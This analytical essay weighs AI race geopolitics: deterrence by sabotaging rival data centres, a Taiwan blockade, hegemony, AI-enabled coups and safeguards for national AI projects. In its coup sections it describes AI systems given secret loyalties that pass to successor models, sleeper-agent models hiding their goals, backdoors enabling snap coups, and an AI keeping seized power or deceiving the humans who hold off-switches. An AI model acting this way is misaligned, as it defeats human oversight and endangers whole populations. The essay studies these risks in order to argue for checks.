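A threat can still deter someone if it makes the attempt pointless. Few people rob a bank if they are certain they can't open the safe. But a rival would have to be nearly certain that sabotage would stop it, and sabotage might fail. According to Mazarr, neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Mowshowitz expects companies to keep backups, and thinks human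 saboteurs will become less effective as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

Mowshowitz also asks what a few months of delay would achieve. It could achieve quite a lot if the leader is only a few months ahead. If America led by seven months and sabotage delayed it by six, its lead would shrink to one month. If America then delayed China by six months, its lead would return to seven, but both countries would reach superintelligence six months later than they would have without sabotage. MAIM could therefore slow the race even if neither side gained on the other.

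Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined government might race anyway. They think MAIM would still be useful, because the government would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. Its rivals could threaten to sabotage the riskiest methods first, which might push it towards safer ones. If it rejected inspections and carried on despite repeated sabotage, its rivals would also know that it was hostile.

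The last step in this reply is doubtful. An American government might protect its data centres simply because somebody had threatened to destroy them. China could then mistake this self-defence for proof that America intended to dominate, which is the security dilemma again.

The threat could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a country could use superintelligence to block an attack, so it would hurry to build it before its rivals struck. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly fears that governments would launch unfinished and unsafe AI to keep the other side from launching first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to slow the race, since an obvious sprint would invite the harshest response. Who is right probably depends on whether governments think they can finish before anyone notices.

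### Would anyone believe the threat?

China would take a huge risk by attacking an American data centre. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review said America might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders might guess this and ignore the threat. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

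Mowshowitz argues that the threat works only if everyone is confident that their rivals take superintelligence seriously and will act. North Korea got the bomb because it correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, so governments would find it easier to pretend that nothing was wrong. He thinks a likely failure is that China means its threat but America doesn't believe it.

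Hendrycks and Khoja have two main answers. The first is that governments' ideas of normal behaviour change with the strategic situation, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The second is that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job. This is convincing for the mildest actions. China might well hack an American AI company without believing that superintelligence is near, but that wouldn't show it was willing to bomb one.

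Their analogy between MAIM and American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons has a similar limit. Iran couldn't respond to an attack by destroying American cities, whereas China and America could both do that to each other.

Secrecy can also get in the way of persuasion. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can ruin a project, but if America thinks its training run failed because of a software bug, it won't learn where China's red line is. To send that message, China would have to reveal that it was responsible, and that would invite retaliation.

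Delaney has put numbers on the whole chain:

1. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months.
3. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that America will back down and not risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to modest changes, since 80% at each step would give 51%. It may also understate deterrence by threat alone, because his second step requires actual attacks. MAIM's greatest success would be for America to believe the threat and never start the project, which would leave China with nothing to attack.

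Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, which helps explain the estimate for America backing down despite its president's talk of winning. An American government could also say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than admitting China had forced it to. Delaney thinks China would have to slow down too, since sabotaging America while racing ahead itself would probably provoke a war.

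### When would a government start a war?

The alternative to limited sabotage is a preventive war, which Burdette and Demelash consider unlikely. They think a country is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense, because a country with a monopoly knows what it would lose and may have better weapons, while a country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over a danger it can only guess at.

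This finding is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on the country that is behind to deter the leader. It also suggests that if one country became dominant, as advocates of racing hope, it might attack a weaker rival just for trying to catch up.

The risk of an attack by the weaker side is probably low, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that America will dominate them, and think an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. The attack would then reduce the chance of domination by 25 percentage points. If a major war would be as bad as domination, they should attack only if the chance of starting one is below 25%. If war would be five times as bad, the limit falls to 5%. No government could reasonably be that confident of avoiding a major war after bombing a nuclear power.

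A government has a reason to attack sooner if waiting would make an attack harder, for example if it expects its rival to bury its data centres next year. Countries with weak AI industries may also be more dangerous than close competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. A deal between the US and China wouldn't necessarily reassure Russia, and under MAIM a single frightened power can start an attack.

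### Taiwan

China could damage American AI without attacking America. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could do this by blockading Taiwan.

A blockade would work slowly, though. If American companies normally doubled their number of chips every year, a year without deliveries would leave them with half as many as they had expected, but no fewer than they started with. That would matter a lot in a race lasting several years, but would do much less to stop an intelligence explosion already running on existing chips.

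American chip policy affects how tempting a blockade of Taiwan looks to China. When the United States cuts China off from advanced chips, China has less to lose if Taiwan's factories close. Sales of Nvidia's H200 give China a small stake in keeping the factories open, because those chips are also made in Taiwan. The controls that protect America's lead might therefore make Taiwan slightly less safe.

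Moving chip production to America, as the competitiveness policy recommends, would eventually make a blockade of Taiwan less useful. But America might then have less reason to defend Taiwan, and while the new factories were being built, China could believe it was losing its chance to act.

A war over Taiwan could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. Delaney thinks that once fighting began, attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish. This may be the most plausible way for China to reach the top of the MAIM ladder, because it would already be at war and wouldn't have to decide whether attacking a data centre was worth starting one.

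### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because MAD kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from attacking first, while under MAIM both sides must always be ready to attack first.

He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which America and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and gather better intelligence on them. America would also keep up in AI, disperse and defend its data centres, and prepare its power grids and hospitals for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

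In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. A country can make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and offer them benefits, such as shared technology. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher combination, in which America would fortify its projects, hide their progress and commit itself to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but say it preserves the chance of an American victory and isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

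Mazarr's plan and MAIM conflict over whether data centres should be protected because they rest on different assumptions about AI progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and very unevenly across the economy and society. Nobody would then become dominant overnight, so both sides could safely protect their projects. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a sudden jump. If they are right, a well-protected American project might force China to choose between surrender and all-out war, and an American promise of restraint would be worth little after the jump.

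The evidence so far fits Mazarr's view better, since China has stayed within several months of America and progress on Epoch AI's index has been steady. But an intelligence explosion would break that pattern, and data centres take years to move. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the centres against criminals and terrorists without burying them, while governments watch for signs that progress is speeding up.

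### Time for an agreement, or a new cause of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last forever. They want it to hold off a destabilising race for some years, until governments can reach an agreement that both sides can verify. They also think MAIM would help bring about that agreement. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to let in inspectors, who could show its rivals that there is nothing worth sabotaging. Governments are unlikely to accept such intrusion without strong pressure.

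Delay also has dangers, however. Kreps argues in her own chapter that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close their rivals are to AGI, so a fast and open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself leads developers to neglect safety. MAIM would lengthen the period that worries Kreps, unless the inspections came early enough to remove most of the uncertainty.

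Whether the extra time is worth the risk of war depends on how often the threats work. Suppose a race carries a 30% risk of losing control of superintelligence, a long slowdown would halve that risk, and threats of sabotage carry a 10% risk of catastrophic war. If the threats always produced the slowdown, the total risk would be about 24%, lower than the race's 30%. If they produced it only a quarter of the time, close to Delaney's estimate for a delay of at least six months, the total would be higher, at about 34%.

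Hendrycks and Khoja would object that this makes the race look too peaceful. They think frightened governments would consider sabotage even if MAIM had never been proposed. If the race had the same 10% risk of war, its total risk would be 37%, and even threats that usually failed would be an improvement. Their case is therefore strongest if governments are already inclined to attack each other's AI projects, because rules about warnings and targets would then reduce an existing danger.

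If governments aren't already inclined to attack each other's AI projects, promoting MAIM could create the danger it is meant to control. One of Delaney's suggestions for people who favour MAIM is to make China more aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence. That might lead Beijing to seek an agreement, but it might also persuade Chinese generals to start planning attacks on data centres. Burdette and Demelash's estimate that preventive war is unlikely, and China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence so far, are reasons to be careful about promoting MAIM.

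Parts of the plan are useful even without the threat of attack. Washington and Beijing could discuss what they would regard as a bid for dominance, and the channel they have agreed to set up for AI incidents would be a natural place to start. They could also fund research into inspections, which Delaney recommends whether or not one favours MAIM. Both steps would make it easier to tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

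## Would a dominant power stay benevolent?

A government would have less reason to sabotage a rival's AI if it expected the rival to treat it well after winning. Advocates of dominance generally assume the winner would be decent, or at least more decent than the other contenders. But good behaviour during a race is weak evidence of how a government would behave once nobody could stop it. Its leaders would change, and some of its present reasons for treating other people well would disappear.

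### Why a secure ruler might hold back

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that even a selfish ruler has a reason to look after his subjects. One of his examples was Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, so people have little reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" like Feng wants another harvest next year, so he takes only part of this one and protects the farmers.

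Olson uses the term "encompassing interest" for a ruler's stake in what his subjects produce. A ruler who collects a third of the national income also gets a third of any increase in it. He will therefore build a road if it adds more than three dollars to the national income for every dollar it costs him.

A hegemon would have a much smaller stake in other countries' prosperity than in its own. Suppose America gained two cents, mostly through trade, from each extra dollar that Brazilians earned. By Olson's logic, it could profit from a policy that cost Brazil almost $50 for every dollar it brought America. Brazilians might be safer under an empire that taxed them than under a hegemon that only gave them orders, because the empire would lose more revenue when their incomes fell.

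Democracy gives a government further reasons for restraint. An autocrat might raise taxes to a third of national income if that rate brought him the most revenue. One more dollar of tax would then shrink national income by three dollars and lose him a dollar of revenue, so he would only break even. A ruling majority that also earned a third of national income at work would also lose a dollar of earnings, so it would prefer lower taxes. Voters can also remove a government that abuses its power.

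Foreigners can't vote an American president out of office. The best evidence that a democracy will treat them well anyway is probably what happened after the Second World War, when, as Olson notes, the victors more or less required Germany, Japan and Italy to adopt democratic institutions in return for independence. But America also needed those countries as allies against the Soviet Union, and a dominant power with no rivals wouldn't need allies.

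Advanced AI might make generosity cheap. Giving everyone in the world $50,000 a year would cost about $400 trillion, roughly four times what the world now produces. If AI raised output a hundredfold, the same payments would take about 4% of the total, and a government that cared even slightly about foreigners might be willing to make them. But greater wealth can't satisfy every ambition, because only one country can be the strongest. Olson points out that autocrats' palaces have burdened their societies less than their pursuit of military power, prestige and territory.

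### When a ruler no longer needs taxpayers

Olson's ruler holds back because he lives off other people's work. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the same logic to a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for humans but wants what they produce. Much of the argument would carry over to a human ruler who had such an AI. The ruler can tax people every year, or take everything now and leave them with little reason to produce any more. Taxing them is at least as profitable when

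δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is the gain from taking everything in the first year, s is what the ruler can take in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar next year is worth to the ruler today. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the ruler will tax people rather than take everything as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan.

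The result depends on theft making people less productive. If the ruler seizes a copper mine and robots then raise its yield from 10 a year to 60, the ruler gains more by seizing the mine than by taxing the miners, however patient the ruler is. Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that s is always smaller than T.

Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but it would have even better uses for its time, so it would leave the mining to them. But this doesn't guarantee the miners a living. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect AI eventually to do virtually everything for less than a human needs to survive. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1. A labourer's hour of the same work would then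 be worth less than $1, which leaves very little to tax.

Governments that live off oil already don't depend much on taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and warns that governments living off AI would also lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper exaggerates when it claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments have spent a lot of oil money on subsidies and public jobs. Their example suggests that a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers can still be generous, but also that people have little power to object if he stops.

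Even a ruler who needs his subjects may ruin them. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats rulers as profit maximisers, and names Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Mao had strong material reasons to want good harvests. But during the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state collected grain based on the inflated figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

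### Promises that nobody can enforce

A hegemon could reassure other countries by promising to respect their property and independence, but Olson's account of autocracy explains why they shouldn't fully believe it. An autocrat would like his subjects to trust him, because they invest more if they don't expect him to confiscate their savings. But no judge can hold him to his word, since a ruler whom judges could overrule wouldn't be an autocrat. Even if he is honest, his successor may think only about getting through the next year. Olson says history has no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected property and contracts. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China would depend on the same kind of promise.

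Thompson thinks that a dominant ruler could gain by committing to limits on its power, such as a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share. Someone else still has to be able to enforce those limits. According to Olson, England got an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights after the revolution of 1688–89 because none of the victorious groups was strong enough to dominate the others, and each wanted insurance against the rest. The same reasoning suggests that other countries should ask for guarantees while the leader in AI is ahead but not yet dominant.

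AI might offer a new way to make promises binding. Davidson and colleagues mention that countries could lock in non-interference treaties. America and China could, for example, put their weapons under AI systems that would refuse to attack the other country, whatever later leaders ordered. This might work between near equals, because each could inspect the other's software, but a country years behind would struggle to tell whether the software contained a hidden exception.

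### How a democracy could lose control of its own AI

A democracy that wins the race could later stop being democratic. Davidson and colleagues examine how a few people, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI more capable than any today, which surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and can run robots good enough to replace soldiers.

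Today, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need soldiers to surround the legislature and officials to carry out his orders, and he might fail because too many of them refused. Robots could be more obedient. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Some of the robots would then follow illegal orders.

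AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might tell its automated researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could make its successor loyal to him too, and so on, until the armed forces were using one of its descendants. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Human engineers would probably notice an attempt to corrupt a major model today, but that protection will weaken as AI does more of the research.

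Even without robots in the army, a few people could plan a coup if they kept the best AI for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years did. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page, from ChatGPT. An executive with a four-month head start could get far better advice on hacking, law and propaganda than any the government had.

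These dangers can reinforce each other. The report describes a hypothetical Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a single national AI project and gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has the AI plant a secret loyalty in all future systems, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House. Reeves probably thinks he is saving the world, but a coup by someone like him would be no easier to reverse than one by someone with worse motives.

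A leader wouldn't need the whole army to stage a coup. Some past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, which kept other forces from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though hardly any in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup with AI, so the size of the risk remains very uncertain.

Amadori and colleagues call sudden takeovers by whoever controls a superintelligence "snap coups", and add that an engineer or an outside hacker could make one possible by inserting a backdoor. If America dominated the world, anyone who seized America this way would dominate the world too. Other countries would have to trust both the American constitution and everyone with access to the American AI.

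The plotters might also lose control of their AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that someone attempting a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI with goals of its own could then keep the power for itself.

### Bad winners and permanent mistakes

A race rewards speed, and in the models described earlier, a team can go faster by cutting corners. Suppose eight of ten contenders are decent and two are ruthless, and being ruthless doubles a contender's chance of winning. The chance of a ruthless winner is then one in three instead of one in five. Selection for ruthlessness could continue after the victory, since running the most powerful institution in the world would appeal to people who want power.

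Competition doesn't always favour the worst side. Olson cites a finding that democracies have been about twice as likely as dictatorships to win wars. This may be because wars have required millions of people to fight and work, and a government that treats them well can get their cooperation more easily. But an AI project might need only a few thousand people, and eventually almost none, so democracies may not have this advantage in an AI race.

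A decent winner could still be wrong about something important. If the British government had been able to fix its values permanently in 1815, women there still couldn't vote. People have usually corrected such mistakes by arguing, protesting, moving abroad or outliving the politicians responsible. Davidson and colleagues cite research arguing that AGI would make it technically possible to "lock in" values or institutions by building AI systems that preserve them indefinitely. Outsiders might be able to stop this if it happened in one country, but there would be no outsiders if one power ruled the whole world.

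A hegemon that didn't lock in its values could eventually pass power to a bad ruler. If each new ruler has a 90% chance of being decent, the chance of ten decent rulers in a row is only about 35%. Locking in its values would instead leave the world stuck with the founder's mistakes. Elections reduce the risk of a bad successor, provided that the ruler can still lose them.

Permanent dominance isn't inevitable, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company or country could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping international regulation. This works only as long as others respect the patents and regulations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it needs to explain why people couldn't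 correct the problem. The coup report explains fairly well why people couldn't rely on strikes and mutinies, since loyal machines do neither. It's harder to rule out corrections that nobody has thought of yet, especially over centuries.

### Living under a kind master

Even if a hegemon never harmed anybody, some philosophers would object to its power. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, whether or not he does. On this view, a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could change his mind.

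*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this definition to a superintelligent AI with limited authority over people. Even a perfectly benevolent AI would dominate them if they couldn't effectively contest its decisions. They might not be able to tell when a decision was arbitrary, because the AI's reasoning could be too complicated for them to follow.

A human hegemon with superintelligence would have a similar advantage over the rest of the world. Even if America stopped dangerous AI projects everywhere, cured malaria and never invaded anyone, Ghanaians would still have to hope that the next president was as kind, and they would have a good reason to avoid offending the current one.

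Someone who cares mainly about avoiding nuclear war could reasonably accept that trade-off. Much of the present world also fails Pettit's standard, since Luxembourg couldn't stop France or Germany from invading it. But Luxembourg could turn to other countries if either of them threatened it, while Ghana would have no other country to turn to under a true hegemon.

The objection is hardest to answer for people who want the hegemon to be both benevolent and unchallengeable. To stop dominating other countries, the hegemon would have to give them real power to overrule it, which they could then use to stop it from enforcing the peace.

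### One Western project or several?

Countries in the leading bloc could partly protect themselves by having more than one AI project. Some advocates of racing want the opposite, a single national project that pools America's chips and researchers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the coup report, considers what merging the projects would change.

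A merger would clearly reduce racing between Western companies. The benefit might be modest, though, because regulation could also restrain them, and competition sometimes helps safety, for example by giving companies a reason to expose flaws in each other's systems.

The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Combining the chips could give America a larger lead and therefore more time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal the models. A single project would probably have better security than several smaller ones, but it would also attract more serious attacks.

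Merging the projects would also concentrate power. A company with competitors has to sell good models fairly soon or lose customers. This gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A monopoly could keep its best models to itself, and no other company would have the expertise to find a secret loyalty in them or the incentive to expose it. If the army bought all its AI from one project, a single backdoor could compromise every weapon that uses AI.

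Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain and that designing either kind of project well matters more than the number of projects. The conclusion depends partly on Hadshar and Davidson's estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates.

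Suppose merging the projects would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raise the risk of dictatorship by five percentage points. Somebody who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose a merger if the risk of losing control is 10%, because merging would reduce it by only two points. If the risk is 50%, they should favour a merger, because it would reduce the risk by ten points.

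### Would more holders be safer?

Defenders of concentrated power can reasonably reply that if many people have dangerous AI, the world's safety depends on the worst of them. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of attempting a catastrophe, and nobody could stop a sole holder from succeeding. The last column shows what share of attempts the other holders would have to stop for a world with several holders to be as safe as a world with one.

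| Number of holders | Chance that at least one tries | Share of attempts the others must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None |
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

Three holders may well be safer than one if they watch each other, but a hundred would have to be almost perfect at stopping attacks. The table assumes the holders act independently. If they colluded, three companies could be nearly as dangerous as one.

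Spreading AI works much better against people who want to rule the world than against people who want to destroy it. Rival AI companies could expose a planned coup or help the government resist it, but they couldn't recall an engineered virus once it was released.

Davidson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They would widely share AI that gives strategic advice, so that no politician had a much better adviser than the opposition. They would keep AI that designs weapons restricted and have several government bodies oversee it. They would give powerful hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and have others monitor how those people used them. Applying different rules to each kind of AI will be difficult if the same model can write a campaign speech and design a weapon.

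### Building checks into a single project

A government that wanted one project could also give it internal checks. Forethought suggests limiting the project to the initial training and safety testing of models. The project would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

Davidson and colleagues want legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee any such project. They also propose more specific measures:

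- Separate human teams would control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all the work.
- Several people would have to approve the largest training runs.
- No individual could command enough military robots to stage a coup.
- The robots would have off-switches that didn't depend on the AI's judgement, and perhaps a strict rule against firing on the country's own citizens.

They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. Forethought's note makes the same point about the checks on a single project, which would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A president can cancel a policy, but a company that stops sharing its best models with customers loses money to competitors.

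Removable safeguards could still prevent many coups. Some leaders would take an easy opportunity to seize power but wouldn't spend months dismantling safeguards to create one. Leaders who don't know who will end up controlling the AI also have a reason to support limits on everyone. Davidson and colleagues point out that George Washington and most of his successors declined to seek a third term. But those presidents had rivals and couldn't have replaced the army with machines.

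### Which safeguards would survive a large lead?

Most countries rely on several checks so that one can fail without disaster. If courts, auditors and legislators each had a 10% chance of missing a plot, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if they all relied on the same technical experts, and the AI fooled those experts, the chance that all three missed it could be close to 10%. Rost argues that when the gap in ability becomes extreme, checks that used to be independent weaken together, because they all depend on people understanding what the AI is doing.

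The table gives a rough judgement of how the main safeguards would do if one AI project got far ahead of everyone else.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Prospects after a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to refuse illegal orders | Nobody secretly retraining it | Poor, if one person controls the training |
| Outside audits for secret loyalties | Skilled auditors with full access | Poor, because their tools would be out of date |
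| Conditions in government contracts | Suppliers that can afford to refuse | Poor, if the government can punish them or go elsewhere |
| Separate teams and joint approval | People still doing important work | Fair, until AI replaces them |
| Human soldiers and simple off-switches | Physical control of weapons | Fair, but the AI might deceive the people involved |
| Several projects with similar AI | None of them getting far ahead | Good while the gap stays small |

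Audits might do better than the table suggests if the auditors saw everything. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model didn't. However, the model's developers hadn't used a superintelligence to hide the objective.

Davidson and colleagues have more confidence in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. There is reason to doubt this, since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after their dispute. Having several suppliers makes this problem worse, because a government can buy from whichever one scrutinises its plans least. But it also makes secret loyalties less dangerous, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one company's AI.

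Preventing a large gap between AI projects within a country seems wiser than relying on safeguards that have to work after one has opened. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. A president could repeal this rule too, but by then several companies would have strong AI and a reason to resist.

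An American government could keep its domestic projects close to one another in capability while all of them stayed well ahead of China's. Americans would then have some protection against a coup. People in other countries would have much less protection, unless some of the leading projects, or the factories that made their chips, were outside American control.

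## Is a balance between great powers enough for critics of concentrated power?

The usual argument for a balance of power is that a country like Ghana or Brazil would have more freedom to act if two powers led in AI than if one did, because it could turn to either for help against the other. The most likely balance in AI has only two members, the United States and China, and many critics of hegemony reject this arrangement too. They think two governments with superintelligence could be nearly as dangerous to everyone else's freedom as one, and more likely to start a war.

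### Between anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are secure only if they avoid the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy. Under anarchy, nobody can restrain violence between groups, while under hierarchy, a ruler keeps order by subordinating everyone else. Deudney calls this republican security theory, after a tradition of political thought that runs from the ancient city-states to the founders of the United States.

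Realists such as Mearsheimer worry mostly about anarchy between states, but a Soviet citizen in 1937 had much more to fear from Stalin's police than from any foreign army. Deudney thinks people can escape both dangers through "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another. His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (2009), is the American union from 1787 to 1861. The states kept their own militias, the federal government had only a small army, and neither could easily dominate the other.

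The example also shows the weaknesses of mutual restraint. Limits on the federal government helped to protect slavery, and the system ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

Restraints can be physical as well as political. Oceans once protected Americans from European armies, but a missile can cross the Atlantic in about half an hour. Deudney concludes that people must now build the restraints that geography used to provide, and that security requires a world government whose members restrain each other. Such a government would differ from Bostrom's singleton, which could defeat any challenge to its supremacy.

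Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican ideas to the control of superintelligence in a 2024 essay. Rendall and colleagues quote the pair's claim that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If so, whoever commanded a superintelligence would be hard to restrain with a constitution. Rost points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are similar in intelligence.

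On Deudney's theory, two superpowers with superintelligence could combine the extremes of anarchy and hierarchy. Relations between Washington and Beijing would be anarchic, because nobody could stop them from fighting. Each bloc might also be hierarchical internally, because nobody there could overrule the people in charge of the AI.

The theory explains what is wrong with a balance of two powers better than it explains how to replace it. In a review of *Bounding Power*, Takashi Inoguchi (2008) complains that Deudney doesn't make clear how the world would get to such a government without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy. AI may also leave very little time to work this out.

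### Ruling together

A balance of power protects great powers from each other, but it sometimes harms smaller countries. In 1772 Austria, Prussia and Russia each annexed part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain an advantage over the others. Two more partitions followed, and by 1795 Poland no longer existed as a state.

Enemies can also collude. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred the other members from having them. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory. The treaty was discriminatory, but it has probably also made nuclear war less likely.

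The US and Chinese governments might each take over their country's leading AI labs and then notice that dangerous systems were getting cheaper to build every year. Both would have an interest in stopping anyone else from building one, so they could jointly take control of the chip supply and let other countries use only the AI they had approved. Everyone else would then live under the joint hegemony of two powers that might still go to war with each other.

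Great powers would find it hard to rule jointly while each wanted allies. After the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union financed much of it. But if AI replaced the soldiers, workers and markets that allies provide, the great powers would have less reason to compete for allies.

Better relations between Washington and Beijing benefit everyone else by making war between the two less likely, but would also make it easier for them to divide up the world. There is little sign of that so far, and the channel they have agreed to set up for AI incidents is far from joint rule.

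### Emergencies that don't end

If the two powers remain enemies, their own citizens may suffer, because a government that always has a dangerous rival also has a constant reason to keep secrets and hold on to extra powers. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, after China had entered the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the emergency stayed in force until 1978.

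The American government already keeps parts of its AI oversight secret. Allison Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that President Trump signed an order on June 2 inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified testing process. In August, officials privately sent the detailed rules to a handful of companies, and the government will not publish them. China's internet regulator also reviews models before release and negotiates the real terms in private.

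Stanger, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks a democracy can't beat China at centralisation and gives up much of what it is competing for if it tries. Her example isn't very alarming by itself, since the scheme is voluntary and publishing its list of tests might help people build cyberweapons. But when the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell which secrets are necessary.

A government can deal with real security risks without giving its intelligence agencies all the power. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, wants to divide control of frontier AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and third parties. Simply weakening the government could also be dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn of both a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control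 everyone and an "absent Leviathan" that loses its authority to private groups with better AI. These two dangers correspond to Deudney's choice between hierarchy and anarchy, but within one country.

Rivalry can also push governments to be less repressive. In 1952 the Truman administration told the Supreme Court that racial segregation helped Soviet propaganda, and two years later the court ruled against segregated schools. A hegemon couldn't use a rival as an excuse for emergency powers, but it also wouldn't face the embarrassment of a rival publicising its abuses.

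### The Vassal's Wager

Countries that can't build leading AI themselves have to get it from someone else. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the consequences as strategic disadvantage and exposure to foreign supply chains. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Tom Davidson, who worked on the coup report, warns that the most powerful systems may end up "overwhelmingly controlled by the United States".

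*Modelling the Geopolitics of AI* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the choice left to a middle power, a country such as Canada or South Korea that matters in world affairs but can't win the AI race. The middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose a Canadian government backs America, seeing a 70% chance that America will win the race, an 80% chance that it will keep control of its AI if it wins, and a 60% chance that it will then leave Canada independent. The chance that all three happen is only about 34%. Even if America were certain to win, the chance would rise only to 48%. The government has chosen the likelier winner, but it can do very little about whether America keeps control of its AI or leaves Canada independent.

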